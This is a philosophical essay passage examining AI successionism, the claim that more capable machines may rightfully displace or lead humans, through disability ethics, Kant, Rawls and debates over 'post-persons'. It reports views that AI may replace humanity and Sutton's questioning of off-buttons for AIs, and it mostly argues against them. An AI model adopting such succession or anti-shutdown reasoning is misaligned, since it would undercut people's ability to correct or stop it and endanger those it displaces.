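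But this gives a strange result if the copies suffer. A thousand identical minds in pain would count for no more than one, even though each might feel all of it. Much depends here on whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, which Shulman and Bostrom leave open. The equation also doesn't rule out replacement. If your c and well-being are both 1, a successor with a well-being of 1,000 would be the worse choice at a c of 0.0005, where it scores 0.5, but the better one at a c of 0.01, where it scores 10.

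Eigenism also addresses a different question from Shiller's. It concerns what a particular agent has reason to want, so a successor could use the same formula to conclude that its own kind should continue and ours need not. Humanists should also be wary of it because an agent who follows it gives little weight to a stranger with whom he shares little. Total utilitarianism at least gives that stranger's happiness the same weight as anyone else's. In that respect it is incompatible with the ranking premise, because no being's welfare counts for more on account of its abilities. But it also implies that resources should go to whoever would gain the most welfare from them, even when the choice is between two humans and one is too ill to benefit much from anything.

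## What ranking by capability implies for weaker humans

Doctors might give the last dose of a medicine to the patient who would benefit more, without thinking that the other patient's suffering matters less. Someone who holds the ranking premise goes further and believes that the more capable of two beings has the stronger claim because it is more capable. A simple test of the premise is to apply it to two people of unequal ability, leaving machines out.

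### Samuel's question to Sutton

For her Vox article, Sigal Samuel asked Richard Sutton whether a less intelligent group of humans should accept being displaced by a more intelligent one. He first suggested that the two groups could coexist, then said that the less intelligent people should be content to lose out.

If cleverer people should live alongside less clever ones, as his first answer holds, then presumably clever machines could live alongside us, and nobody has to accept a succession in which humans disappear. His second answer is more consistent with his views on AI, but it requires people to be content with their own loss because somebody else is smarter.

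Sutton may have meant something mild. His brief remark doesn't show whether he had in mind a loss like coming second in a chess tournament or one like being driven off one's land. But he has said harsher things elsewhere. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay in which David Price reports Sutton's view that if AI becomes smarter than people and can therefore be more powerful, there is no reason it shouldn't be. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton began his reply, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Many humanists would agree that human DNA isn't sacred and still regard wiping out humanity as murder.

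### The consistency argument

Samuel's question suggests an argument against the ranking premise:

1. If greater capability entitles machines to displace humans, it also entitles abler humans to displace less able ones.
2. Abler humans have no such title.
3. So greater capability does not entitle machines to displace humans.

The first premise is true because a reason applies wherever the same facts hold. If a landlord evicts one tenant for paying late and keeps another who pays just as late, lateness was not his whole reason. Similarly, if successionists say that machines may displace us because they are more capable, but that gifted people may not displace less gifted people, they must have some further reason.

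Nearly everyone accepts the second premise. Thomas Jefferson gave the classic example in an 1809 letter, writing that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson violated this principle by enslaving hundreds of people, but his conduct is not an objection to it.

The conclusion removes only one justification for succession, so it leaves Shiller's case for happier successors and Sutton's argument from inevitability untouched.

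### Marginal cases

Philosophers who write about animals have long used a similar argument, called the argument from marginal cases. Most people think it is permissible to kill a pig for food but not to kill a human being, and many explain the difference by saying that humans can reason, talk and plan. But some humans can do these things no better than a pig. If the explanation is right, killing those humans should be as easy to justify as killing pigs. If that is unacceptable, the explanation must be wrong or incomplete.

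Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, accepts much of the explanation. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, he recalls asking his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than to kill a squirrel outside the window. They always cited higher psychological capacities such as self-consciousness, and he couldn't remember anyone saying "because we are members of the human species". He thinks they were right, and that these capacities give us our higher moral status. It follows that people with purely physical disabilities have the same status as everyone else. But he questions whether the same is true of people born with capacities and potential no greater than a chimpanzee's, whom he calls radically cognitively limited.

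McMahan quotes Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, as saying that she does not know what it means for a human to have the cognition of an animal. He answers with the example of a fetus at seven months, which may be conscious but cannot understand words or reason about means and ends, whereas a chimpanzee can do both to some degree. If a genetic defect stopped the fetus's brain from developing further, it could grow into an adult whose mind stayed at that level. The example shows that comparing a human's cognition with an animal's makes sense for some possible humans, but not that doctors or philosophers can reliably recognise them.

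Peter Singer's basic principle is that similar interests count equally, whoever has them, though his position is easy to confuse with the ranking premise. As Bonnie Steinbock explains in *Speciesism and the idea of equality* (1978), Singer thinks the needs and interests of a race or sex would deserve no less consideration even if its members really were less intelligent. In his view, the racist's main mistake is therefore not a factual one about intelligence. Singer's answer to Samuel's question would be that the less intelligent group has no reason to give way.

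In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer proposes replacing the belief that all human lives are equally valuable with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals. He argues that a being who makes plans and looks forward to things loses more by dying than one who lives from moment to moment. In *The Discordant Singer*, Alford quotes him as saying that the lives of some chimpanzees, dogs and pigs are surely more valuable than those of some humans. Alford argues that Singer's treatment of disability is inconsistent with his generous treatment of the global poor.

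On Singer's graduated view, a superintelligence with plans for the next thousand years could rank above any of us. If we could save either the machine or a person, but not both, we might have to save the machine. But the machine would not be justified in killing us just for its convenience, because our interest in living is much stronger than its interest in a slightly larger data centre. Singer's view therefore allows capability to affect whose life we should save, but doesn't give the more capable a general right to displace the less capable.

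### Why Singer and Kittay draw opposite conclusions

Most people are inclined to believe all of the following:

- All human beings have the same moral status, and it is higher than any animal's.
- A being's moral status depends only on its psychological capacities.
- Some human beings have capacities no greater than those of some animals.

These claims cannot all be true. Singer and McMahan are confident that some humans are no more capable than some animals and that species membership cannot matter in itself, so they reject the claim that all humans have equal standing. Singer also concludes that we should treat animals far better than we do, and has devoted much of his career to arguing for this. Kittay is most confident that her daughter is nobody's inferior, so she rejects the view that capacities determine status.

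In its review of Kittay's book *Love's Labor*, the New York Review of Books describes Sesha as someone who will never walk, talk or read. Other people must wash, feed and dress her, and she can't tell them where it hurts when she is ill. She connects with others most strongly through her affection and delight. Kittay argues that every human being has survived only because somebody cared for them, and that carers need society to recognise the worth of the person they care for. In the interview *Disability, dependency, and care*, she calls carers "dependency workers" and says that they need care and public support too. On this view, people have standing because of their place in human relationships, and they keep it however they score on a test.

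McMahan can object that a relationship gives reasons mainly to the people in it. Sesha's parents have special reasons to look after her, but these don't explain why a stranger must not kill her, or what protects an orphan nobody loves. Kittay replies that being human is itself a social relationship, rather like belonging to a family, and one that strangers share. That covers the orphan, but a critic can still ask why this family has the boundaries it does. In *The personal is philosophical is political* (2009), Kittay also defends arguing from her own experience. A mother's love doesn't prove that her child has equal status, but people who live with someone for decades notice abilities that a visitor would miss.

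Michael Bérubé, a literature professor whose son Jamie has Down syndrome, gives examples of such abilities. Singer wrote in 1994 that parents cannot expect a child with Down syndrome to appreciate science fiction or learn a foreign language. In *More untimely stuff about disability*, Bérubé (2008) reports that Jamie loved *Galaxy Quest*, could ask for goat's cheese in French, and had spent five years discussing with his father why people eat some animals and not others. These examples show how badly an expert can misjudge what other people are capable of, and anyone who wanted to distribute rights by capability would have to rely on such judgements. They don't refute McMahan, whose argument concerns people with far more severe limitations.

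At the conference Bérubé describes, Singer suggested that he would have more in common with a rational alien disguised as a human than with a person with severe cognitive disabilities. Bérubé joked about welcoming "our new rational-alien overlords", but a successionist could seriously make Singer's remark about machines. Yet having more in common with someone is a poor reason to prefer their survival. A physicist may have more in common with a foreign physicist than with his own grandmother, and that doesn't justify giving her house to the foreign physicist.

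Successionists have borrowed the term "speciesism" from this debate for a different purpose. Lovely writes in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to protect humans from AI-driven extinction "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Singer uses the charge to demand more protection for animals, which are weaker than we are. If an AI is conscious, the same reasoning supports protecting it, but not withdrawing protection from humans.

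Humanists should also be careful about how they defend eating meat. Someone who says he may kill a pig because he is more intelligent than it has accepted a rule that a superintelligence could apply to him. He could say instead that killing requires a much better reason than wanting a meal, or that pigs lose less by dying than people do. But the second answer invites the reply that people might lose less by dying than superintelligences would.

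### Ways to escape the consistency argument

#### A difference of kind

A successionist may say that AIs differ from humans in kind, while humans differ from each other only in degree. If the difference in kind is that machines are made of silicon, it is no better a basis for rights than the DNA that Sutton dismisses. If it is an ability that no human has, such as rebuilding one's own mind, then some humans also entirely lack an ability that others have, since most adults can speak and Sesha cannot. The successionist would have to explain why a person should lose her place in the world because she can't rebuild her own mind, but not because she can't speak.

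He might reply that only some abilities confer a higher moral status, but he would then be relying on a theory of status thresholds, and intelligence alone would no longer justify displacement.

A related dispute is about whether intelligence is a single quantity. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to a scale that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that later GPT models are more intelligent than earlier ones in the ordinary sense, and that at some point their successors will surpass us. Alexander seems right about the direction of progress, and his argument about AI risk requires only that. The ranking premise requires more, because two beings with different strengths may have no overall order. If Pinker is right, it will often be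 unclear who should displace whom. But a single scale would include both humans and machines, so the successionist could no longer claim that they differ in kind.

#### Only vast gaps count

A successionist could say that superiority gives a right to displace others only when the gap is larger than any between two humans, so that no human could displace another. This is consistent, but the rule looks designed to produce the answer he wants, and it doesn't fully work.

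No single scale measures capability, but suppose one did, and the least able human scored 5, the average adult 100 and the ablest 200. The largest gap between humans would be 195, so a being would have to lead a human by more than 195 to displace them. A machine that scored 300 may then displace the average adult, whom it leads by 200, but not the ablest human, whom it leads by only 100. The rule would allow ordinary people to be displaced first and protect the ablest until a machine scored above 395. A humanist would find that as objectionable as one human group displacing another.

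The largest capability gap between humans may also grow. Sutton counts humans augmented by AI among the possible successors, and an augmented human who scored 300 would gain the same right to displace ordinary people as the machine. The successionist could raise the required gap again, but then the machine that scores 300 would lose its right too. If he leaves the gap where it is, he accepts that some humans may displace others, which the rule was meant to prevent.

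#### Who should lead, not who may live

Many successionists would say they are talking about leadership and don't want anyone to die. A humanist can accept some version of this, but the consistency argument applies to leadership too. A doctor knows far more about medicine than her patient, but she still may not operate on him against his will. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

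John Stuart Mill went further than most democrats in rewarding ability, proposing in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that educated people get extra votes. But he wanted nearly every adult to have at least one vote, and he insisted that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else and legislate for their own benefit. His reasoning supports giving very capable machines some influence over policy, perhaps a great deal, but not letting them govern unchecked.

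People can also give an expert authority and keep the right to take it back. Sutton seems to dislike such conditions for AI. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that he compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but voters can remove a minister from office without killing her. If an AI has interests of its own, we may need to separate the power to dismiss it from the power to delete it.

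Some people who build AI also oppose permanent rule by machines. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Wang, as saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and that all humans should have more agency. He expects superintelligence but still rejects the handover, so one can believe that machines will be far more capable than people without concluding that they should rule.

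Leadership and survival are also hard to separate in practice. Whoever controls a country's food, energy and police can decide who lives, so people without political power would depend on the ruler's goodwill. A successionist who wants machines only to lead therefore has to say what would protect the people those machines lead, particularly those who have nothing to offer in return.

#### Accepting the conclusion

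A successionist can also reject the argument's second premise and agree that abler humans may displace less able ones. Nick Land comes close to this view, and so does Sutton's second answer to Samuel if we read it literally. The consistency argument can't refute this view, because the view is already consistent. But it does show that the view applies to humans as well as machines, and anyone a successionist hopes to persuade of it should know this.

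Such a person may say that he would accept being displaced by someone cleverer. That would be sincere, and perhaps generous, but it gives him no right to accept it on behalf of others. He also needs to explain why he ranks people by intelligence. A commenter on Bérubé's post asked what makes cognitive ability so special, apart from the fact that philosophers believe they have lots of it. The same question applies to AI researchers. A farmer, a nurse or a long-distance runner might rank people by something else.

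Bérubé offers a further reason that doesn't depend on a theory of human worth. He told McMahan that every attempt to exclude some humans from the class of beings with rights has had "vicious and catastrophic results", so we should include every human being who is born. He was happy to consider adding animals too. McMahan answered that he still wanted to know what makes killing a person morally different from killing a squirrel. That is a reasonable philosophical question, but a society can adopt Bérubé's rule without answering it, just as people can ban duelling without agreeing on a theory of honour. The case for the rule is that those who decide which humans count are often wrong and usually stand to gain from the decision, and this would still be true if they were successionists who owned shares in AI companies.

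### Winning a competition and taking what others have

The ranking premise gets some of its appeal from cases in which capability does create a right. The best runner should win the race, and a restaurant that cooks better food may take its rival's customers. But fair competitions limit what the loser can lose. Winning a race gives the runner no right to the other runners' property, and a person who fails in business normally keeps his vote, his freedom and his life.

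If Sutton meant only that less able people should accept such defeats, most humanists would agree, adding that a person can accept a defeat and still be disappointed by it. Justifying the dispossession of less able people requires a separate argument, because a right to win what is at stake in a competition doesn't include a right to decide that everything is at stake.

Fair rules may still fail to protect people if the gap in ability becomes very large. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply and breeders stopped replacing them. If machines could do all paid work for less than it costs to feed a person, people who live by their labour could lose their means of survival without anyone robbing them or breaking a contract. A humanist who accepts the market therefore also needs to guarantee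 everyone a minimum that doesn't depend on success in the market.

Sutton's first answer, coexistence, would require such guarantees. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 essay in which Altman, the head of OpenAI, doubts that coexistence would last. He wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict because only one can be, and he hoped that humans and machines would merge. His premise is true of dominance, but two groups can both have most other things people want, such as enough to eat. Whether the stronger group would leave the weaker one its share depends on what the stronger group values and what restrains it.

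McMahan rejects the common idea that someone is badly off if her life falls short of what is normal for her species. Our earliest ancestors may have had minds more like a chimpanzee's than like ours, and the norm rose as later generations became more capable. If the idea were right, those ancestors would have become worse off long after they died, although nothing in their lives had changed. Successionists who regard AIs as our descendants could make a similar mistake by measuring us against the AIs and concluding that every human life is impoverished.

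McMahan proposes measuring each individual's well-being against what is possible for that individual, and calls the result "fortune". Equality of fortune would require everyone to do equally well on their own scale. If a human's well-being could reach 100 and a machine's could reach 10,000, a human at 80 and a machine at 8,000 would have equal fortune. Achieving this would take far less from the machines than making humans as well off as themselves, and most people would probably be glad of a life at 80. But a well-kept dog can also have excellent fortune. The standard doesn't give humans a say in their future or forbid killing them painlessly, so a humanist would also want humans to have rights.

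He also observes that no egalitarian he knows of demands large sacrifices from other people to benefit the radically cognitively limited, and he suspects from this that the belief in their equal status is shallower than people suppose. But equal status doesn't by itself settle how much each person should receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* mentions health economists who give less weight to extra years of life with a disability but insist this is compatible with disabled people's equal moral status. Whether or not they are right, people who hesitate to make large sacrifices for someone may still firmly believe that killing her would be murder.

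### The comparison with eugenics

Critics often say that successionism is a new form of eugenics. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement. But an idea's origins don't show that it is wrong. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics to promote eugenics, and epidemiologists still use their methods to save lives. The comparison matters only if successionism repeats what was wrong with eugenics.

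Galton, a cousin of Darwin's, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists believed that intelligence and character were largely hereditary, that people with poor heredity were having too many children, and that society should encourage the "fit" to breed and discourage or prevent the "unfit" from doing so. Galton considered this kinder than natural selection, which produces too many creatures and lets most of them die. Governments soon used force. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Later research found no good evidence that Buck or her daughter was intellectually disabled. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Between 1939 and 1945, the Nazis also murdered at least 200,000 disabled people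 in institutions.

The ranking premise shares this doctrine's central moral idea, that less able people have a weaker claim to a place in the future. It also encourages its supporters to treat living people as an obstacle to better ones. Shiller doesn't rank anyone's claims, but his plan for a gradual extinction through smaller families resembles Galton's gentler version. Unlike Virginia's legislators, he rules out force. A government that adopted his aim and met resistance would face the same temptation to use force that earlier governments gave in to.

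Successionism resembles eugenics less in other respects. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity and keep it in charge, while successionists are willing to see it replaced. Eugenicists singled out the poor, the disabled and despised races, often on the basis of bad science, while most successionists think machines will surpass all humans. In theory this puts everyone in the same position, but people with little money and few marketable skills would probably suffer first, because the rich could pay for protection or augmentation. The charge of eugenics is mostly unfair to successionists who don't rely on the ranking premise.

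Some people who oppose replacing humanity with machines are also interested in breeding cleverer people. Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026) describes Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute trying to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity. He concluded that he wasn't smart enough, and in 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing the genes of human embryos. He hopes that parents will choose to have more intelligent children, and that some of these children will learn how to keep AI's goals compatible with our survival.

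His method is closer to Galton's than anything Sutton proposes, but his aim is to protect people, including those much less intelligent than the children he has in mind. Leaving the choice to parents avoids the worst feature of the old eugenics, although parents may feel pressure to edit if everyone else does. A humanist can support the plan or oppose it as too risky for the children, but can't accept a rule that these children, if they turn out to be geniuses, would have a greater right to the world than their classmates.

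## Human dignity and the problem of beings above us

A humanist who denies that ability gives anyone a right to displace others still has to say what protects the less able. Many humanists answer that dignity protects them, and that it does not vary with ability, so a professor and her least able student have it equally. It is less clear whether the student would also have as much dignity as a superintelligence.

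Suppose a fire on a ship traps five passengers in one compartment and an artificial mind called Vega in another. Vega is conscious and as far above us mentally as we are above sheep. It has no backup copy and will die if the fire reaches it. The captain might face either of two choices. In the rescue case, she can reach only one compartment in time to save whoever is inside. In the sacrifice case, the passengers will survive if she does nothing, but she can save Vega by pumping the air out of their compartment, which would put out the fire and kill all five.

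### Kant's rational agents

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant contrasted dignity with price. Something with a price, such as the ship's engine, can be replaced by an equivalent, but a being with dignity has no equivalent. The captain therefore can't justify sacrificing five passengers for Vega by calculating that Vega is worth more than all of them together.

Kant thought that rational beings have dignity because they can act on principles they judge to be right, and not just on their strongest desire. He also thought we must never treat such beings merely as means. A being doesn't have to excel at acting on principle to have this dignity. A slow-witted sailor who could hide a fault in the engine, but knows he ought to report it, is as much a moral agent as Vega.

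The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the protection that philosophers usually have in mind as a very stringent presumption against destroying a being or experimenting on it. That rules out the sacrifice but is less decisive about the rescue, because the captain doesn't use the people she leaves behind as a means to anything. Most of us would save the five, since each of them has as strong a claim as Vega. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers don't count in such cases, so the captain might as well toss a coin. Vega's intelligence doesn't give it priority on either view.

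In a 1755 book on the heavens, Kant supposed that other planets had inhabitants whose minds improved with distance from the sun, and that the most distant might look on Newton as we look on an ape. More than thirty years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he wrote that nobody may use a human being merely as a means, "not even God". He asserted this without proving it, but it shows that he did not base human dignity on our being the most intelligent beings.

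Kant's account leaves out some humans. A newborn baby among the five passengers, for example, couldn't yet act on principles. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, review the ways philosophers have tried to include her. Some replace practical reason with another capacity, such as self-awareness or planning for the future, but a newborn lacks these too. Others appeal to her potential to become an adult, but an unfertilised egg and a sperm together also have that potential, and few people think such a pair has rights. Still others include her because she belongs to a species whose adults can normally reason, but Clarke and Savulescu find it unclear why other members' abilities should give her a status.

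Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, suggests in *One Another's Equals* (2017) that we should consider a human life as a whole rather than at a single moment. A baby is then at the beginning of a rational agent's life, and a person with dementia may be near the end of one. He regards a profoundly disabled person as someone whose development towards rational agency went wrong. This view works well for babies and people with dementia, but less well for the radically limited people McMahan describes, who never had the potential to reason. A humanist may need something like Kittay's appeal to relationships to protect them.

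AIs may also have dignity on Kant's account. If Vega can act on principle, it has dignity, and the captain may not kill it to save the passengers. Kant would have wanted more evidence than fluent talk about duty, because he thought moral agents must be free, and nobody knows how to test a machine for that kind of freedom. But he attributed dignity to all rational beings, so a humanist who relies on him can't deny it to machines merely because they are machines.

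### The image of God

The religious account covers the baby more easily. On this account, human worth comes from being created in God's image and not from anything a person can do. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two of the Church's departments, calls intelligence a gift and an essential part of how humans are made in God's image. It also says that a person's worth does not depend on skills, achievements or success, and remains intact in an unborn child or someone who is unconscious. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical is titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, or "magnificent humanity". The dignity in question belongs just as much to people who have achieved nothing, though the word "magnificent" might suggest human achievements.

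Christian theology has long had an answer to the worry that, if humans resemble God partly by being intelligent, a more intelligent being might resemble him more closely and so be worth more. It has always recognized angels as superior minds, and Thomas Aquinas held that, as purer intellects, they are in that respect more like God than we are. Yet Christians have not concluded that an angel may kill five people to save itself. On their view, God gives each human being a worth that no other creature may override, and Vega would be one more superior mind in a universe that already had many.

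A reader who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept this. They may still agree with the Church about how to treat disabled people, but they would need a different reason. The religious account is also less clear about Vega than about the passengers. If only beings made in God's image have this worth, and Vega is not one of them, a conscious and suffering machine could need some other protection. A believer can say that cruelty to it is wrong, as cruelty to animals is, without saying it has human dignity.

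### Points inside a circle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls tried to explain equality without religion or Kant's theory of freedom. He based it on the abilities to have a sense of justice and to form a conception of one's own good. People have these abilities in different degrees, but Rawls said that anyone who has them to a certain minimum degree is owed justice as fully as anyone else. He called such a feature a range property and compared it to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as a point near the centre.

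Richard Arneson, a political philosopher, asked in 1999 why differences above the minimum for full moral status shouldn't count. Suppose we could score people's capacity for moral reasoning and put the threshold at 20. A human who scores 21 then has full status and an ape who scores 19 does not, yet a human who scores 90 has the same status as the one who scores 21. If the capacity matters enough to put one being so far above another, it seems strange that having much more of it makes no difference.

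Drawing a circle on the scale doesn't answer Arneson, because we could draw it anywhere or draw several. Waldron replies that a range needs a reason from outside the scale. Gretna is on the border with England and Stirling is in the middle of Scotland, but both count as equally in Scotland, because the point of asking is to find out which law applies. Waldron finds a similar reason in John Locke. For Locke, anyone who can understand that God exists and has given him duties is answerable to God, however well he understands it. Waldron doubts that the argument works as well without God.

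One secular version is Ian Carter's 2011 argument that respecting people as agents involves treating them as opaque. We check that an adult has the minimum ability to run her own life and then decline to look further and grade her, much as an election official checks a voter's age but not her understanding of economics. Grading her would be disrespectful, so we have a reason to ignore the differences that Arneson points to.

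Carter's reply works well among humans, but it is harder to apply to Vega. Parents don't treat a three-year-old as opaque, because they can see what she is about to do wrong and why. If Vega could see through the passengers as easily, it might conclude that they fell below the minimum for being left to run their own lives. Vega would be mistaken if the minimum depends on what a being needs to understand to live its own life, since the passengers understand enough to live theirs, but it might be right if the minimum depends on how an agent compares with others.

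Another response concedes much of Arneson's point. The 2025 paper *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference in moral status, and that large differences between beings on opposite sides come from how far each is from it. It concludes that there is no principled way to hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are superior to animals. A humanist who accepted this could give up either belief. Waldron separates the two beliefs, calling equality among humans "distinctive" if it places them above animals and "continuous" if it does not.

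Giving up the claim to superiority over animals would protect humans well. Tom Regan thinks that every being with beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future has the same moral status. On this view, Vega would have no higher status than the passengers, however clever it was. But the ship's dog would also have the same status as the passengers, and most humanists eat animals and take medicines tested on animals. Anyone who ranks humans above dogs because of their minds has to explain why Vega does not rank above humans.

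### Whether there is a higher threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan tried to explain this in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He thinks persons are beings who can reason about what to do and hold each other accountable by demanding and giving reasons. This capacity is all or nothing, and dogs lack it. If engineers made someone much better at reasoning this way, Buchanan says, they would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status". Vega could therefore reason far better than the passengers and still be their moral equal.

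Buchanan also asks what a higher status would consist in. If persons are already inviolable, so that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others, a being above them can't be more inviolable. Nobody has described the ability that would lift a being into the higher category, either. He warns that failing to imagine a higher status doesn't make the idea incoherent, but he finds the claim that one could exist unconvincing until someone describes the threshold for it.

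McMahan rejects the point about inviolability. Many people think it permissible to kill a few innocent people if that is the only way to save an enormous number. If they are right, inviolability has degrees. If it is permissible to kill one innocent human to save 10,000 others, there might be a being so inviolable that killing it would be permissible only to save a million. McMahan calls such beings "supra-persons". Shulman and Bostrom's super-patients are much the same.

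Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, accepts McMahan's point and argues that "post-persons" probably could exist. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas between strong thresholds, beyond which no improvement in an ability affects status, and weak thresholds, beyond which moderate improvements don't affect status but very large ones might. Similarly, a language school can put everyone with a middling knowledge of Spanish in the same intermediate class, including those who only just avoided the beginners' class, and still have an advanced class. If the whole human range counts as a moderate variation, all human persons can have equal status while Vega has a higher status.

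Agar next explains why we can't describe the higher class. Anyone who properly understands a kind of reasoning can do it, at least haltingly, just as anyone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can write out the main steps of the proof. If we could understand the reasoning that makes someone a post-person, we would be post-persons ourselves, though perhaps not very bright ones. So we should expect to be unable to describe the higher threshold whether or not it exists. Agar thinks we should defer to sincere beings with better minds, as a moderately talented student defers to a great mathematician.

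Agar argues from the moral statuses we already know that such beings would probably find a higher threshold. Rocks have no status, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning seems to have no upper limit, just as mathematics has none. Since three statuses appear in the small range of minds we have experienced, he thinks there are probably more in the vast range above us. He considers this stronger than the argument that life must exist elsewhere because it exists on Earth, which extrapolates from a single planet.

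Three cases are still very few, and they don't form a series in practical reasoning. Sheep count for more than rocks because sheep can suffer, not because they reason better. Persons count for more than sheep, if they do, because persons can ask whether what they are doing is right. Only the step from sheep to persons involves the ability Agar wants to extrapolate, and it is a step from lacking that ability to having it. Vega wouldn't take another such step by reasoning better. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand any explanation, given enough time and memory. If he is right, Vega differs from us in speed and memory, and we have no reason to expect a kind of moral reasoning that we could never follow. But he may be wrong, and even if he is right, a proof that would take us a million years to read is beyond us in practice.

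Deference is also harder to justify here than in mathematics. Students trust mathematicians partly because other mathematicians can check their proofs, and because mathematicians rarely gain by misleading them about a theorem. Vega, by contrast, would be telling us that Vega matters more than we do. Agar stipulates that the superior beings are sincere, but we would need a way to verify this, and sincere people can still favour themselves.

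In *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, Gray doubts that post-persons would gain moral status from their powers and suggests that they might lose some. Gray connects moral status with vulnerability. A being that could control its mental states might switch off its terror as the fire approached, while the passengers could not. This gives the captain a reason to comfort the passengers first. But vulnerability seems a poor measure of status, because by the same reasoning a brave passenger would matter less than a timid one.

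So Buchanan hasn't shown that post-persons are impossible, and Agar hasn't shown that they are likely. Clarke and Savulescu think this uncertainty should affect what we do. They imagine that we can save either one human or one post-human. Saving the human is wrong if the post-human has higher status, while saving either is permissible if they are equal. They conclude that we should save the post-human, because doing so carries no risk of acting wrongly.

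Their argument has two weak points even in that simple case. If the two are equals, each may be owed an equal chance, and always choosing the post-human denies the human that chance. They also leave out the possibility that the cleverer being has a lower status, a serious omission for an AI, which may not be conscious. In the captain's rescue, the argument fails for a further reason. If Vega is the passengers' equal, most people think the captain must save the five, so either choice could turn out to be wrong. If the captain thinks there is a 10% chance that Vega counts for as much as twenty people and a 90% chance that it counts for one, its expected weight is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 people, and she should save the five. At a 25% chance, it would be 5.75 people, and she should save Vega. A Kantian would reject the whole calculation because it treats persons as exchangeable quantities.

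### Whether our protection depends on being at the top

Even if Vega had a higher status, that alone would not permit sacrificing the five passengers. McMahan's argument shows how sacrificing Vega could be harder to justify than sacrificing one of us, but it doesn't follow that sacrificing the passengers becomes easier to justify. He does think that in an emergency where somebody must die, ordinary persons would probably be the better ones to sacrifice.

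Agar thinks the danger to us would extend well beyond emergencies, to "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. We don't allow researchers to kill people for medical knowledge, however valuable, but we do allow them to kill monkeys. If post-persons fell ill, human beings might be their ideal experimental subjects, since we would be their close relatives. With their greater minds, they would also find uses for us that we can't foresee, as humans have found uses for many things that apes ignore. Agar mentions Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will eventually turn all matter into a substrate for thought, which could include the matter in our bodies.

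Whether we would still be protected from sacrifice for such benefits if post-persons appeared depends on why it is wrong to sacrifice persons now. One explanation is that persons can reason about what to do. We would keep that ability, and therefore our protection. The other is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case we would lose our protection once beings of higher status appeared. Agar prefers the second explanation because, in other cases, beings of higher status seem entitled to use those of lower status. For example, we feed carrots to rabbits and perform painful experiments on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases.

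Agar's examples don't support one explanation over the other. Carrots can't feel anything and monkeys, on the usual view, aren't persons, so both lack whatever protects persons, and both explanations imply that we may use them. To support his explanation, Agar would need an example of a being that was inviolable until a superior arrived, and he has none. Carrots had no rights to lose when rabbits evolved. The religious tradition and Kant both describe superior beings and deny that we are available for their use. They show that the idea of dignity doesn't require its owner to be the highest kind of being, though they don't prove Agar wrong.

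This matters more for humanism than whether post-persons are possible. If our protection comes from what we are like, Vega may outrank the passengers and still be forbidden to kill them. Its status might give it priority over one of them for a place in the lifeboat, which many humanists would dislike, but would not entitle it to take their air.

### Agar's case against creating post-persons

Agar concludes, as he did in *Humanity's End*, that we should not create post-persons, beings whose claims would override ours. He assumes that they would treat us exactly as morality requires, so we could complain about the people who created them but not about how they treated us. He compares this with climate change. If food runs short in a hotter world and officials share it out fairly, those who go hungry have a complaint against the earlier generations who burned fossil fuels, but not against the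 officials. Agar describes post-persons as especially needy, with needs that would take precedence over ours. He argues that we have no duty to create those needs and can avoid them by not creating post-persons.

He doubts that post-persons would compensate us. Researchers have used monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but nobody would put a sick monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for treatment. Post-persons might similarly meet all of their own needs before ours.

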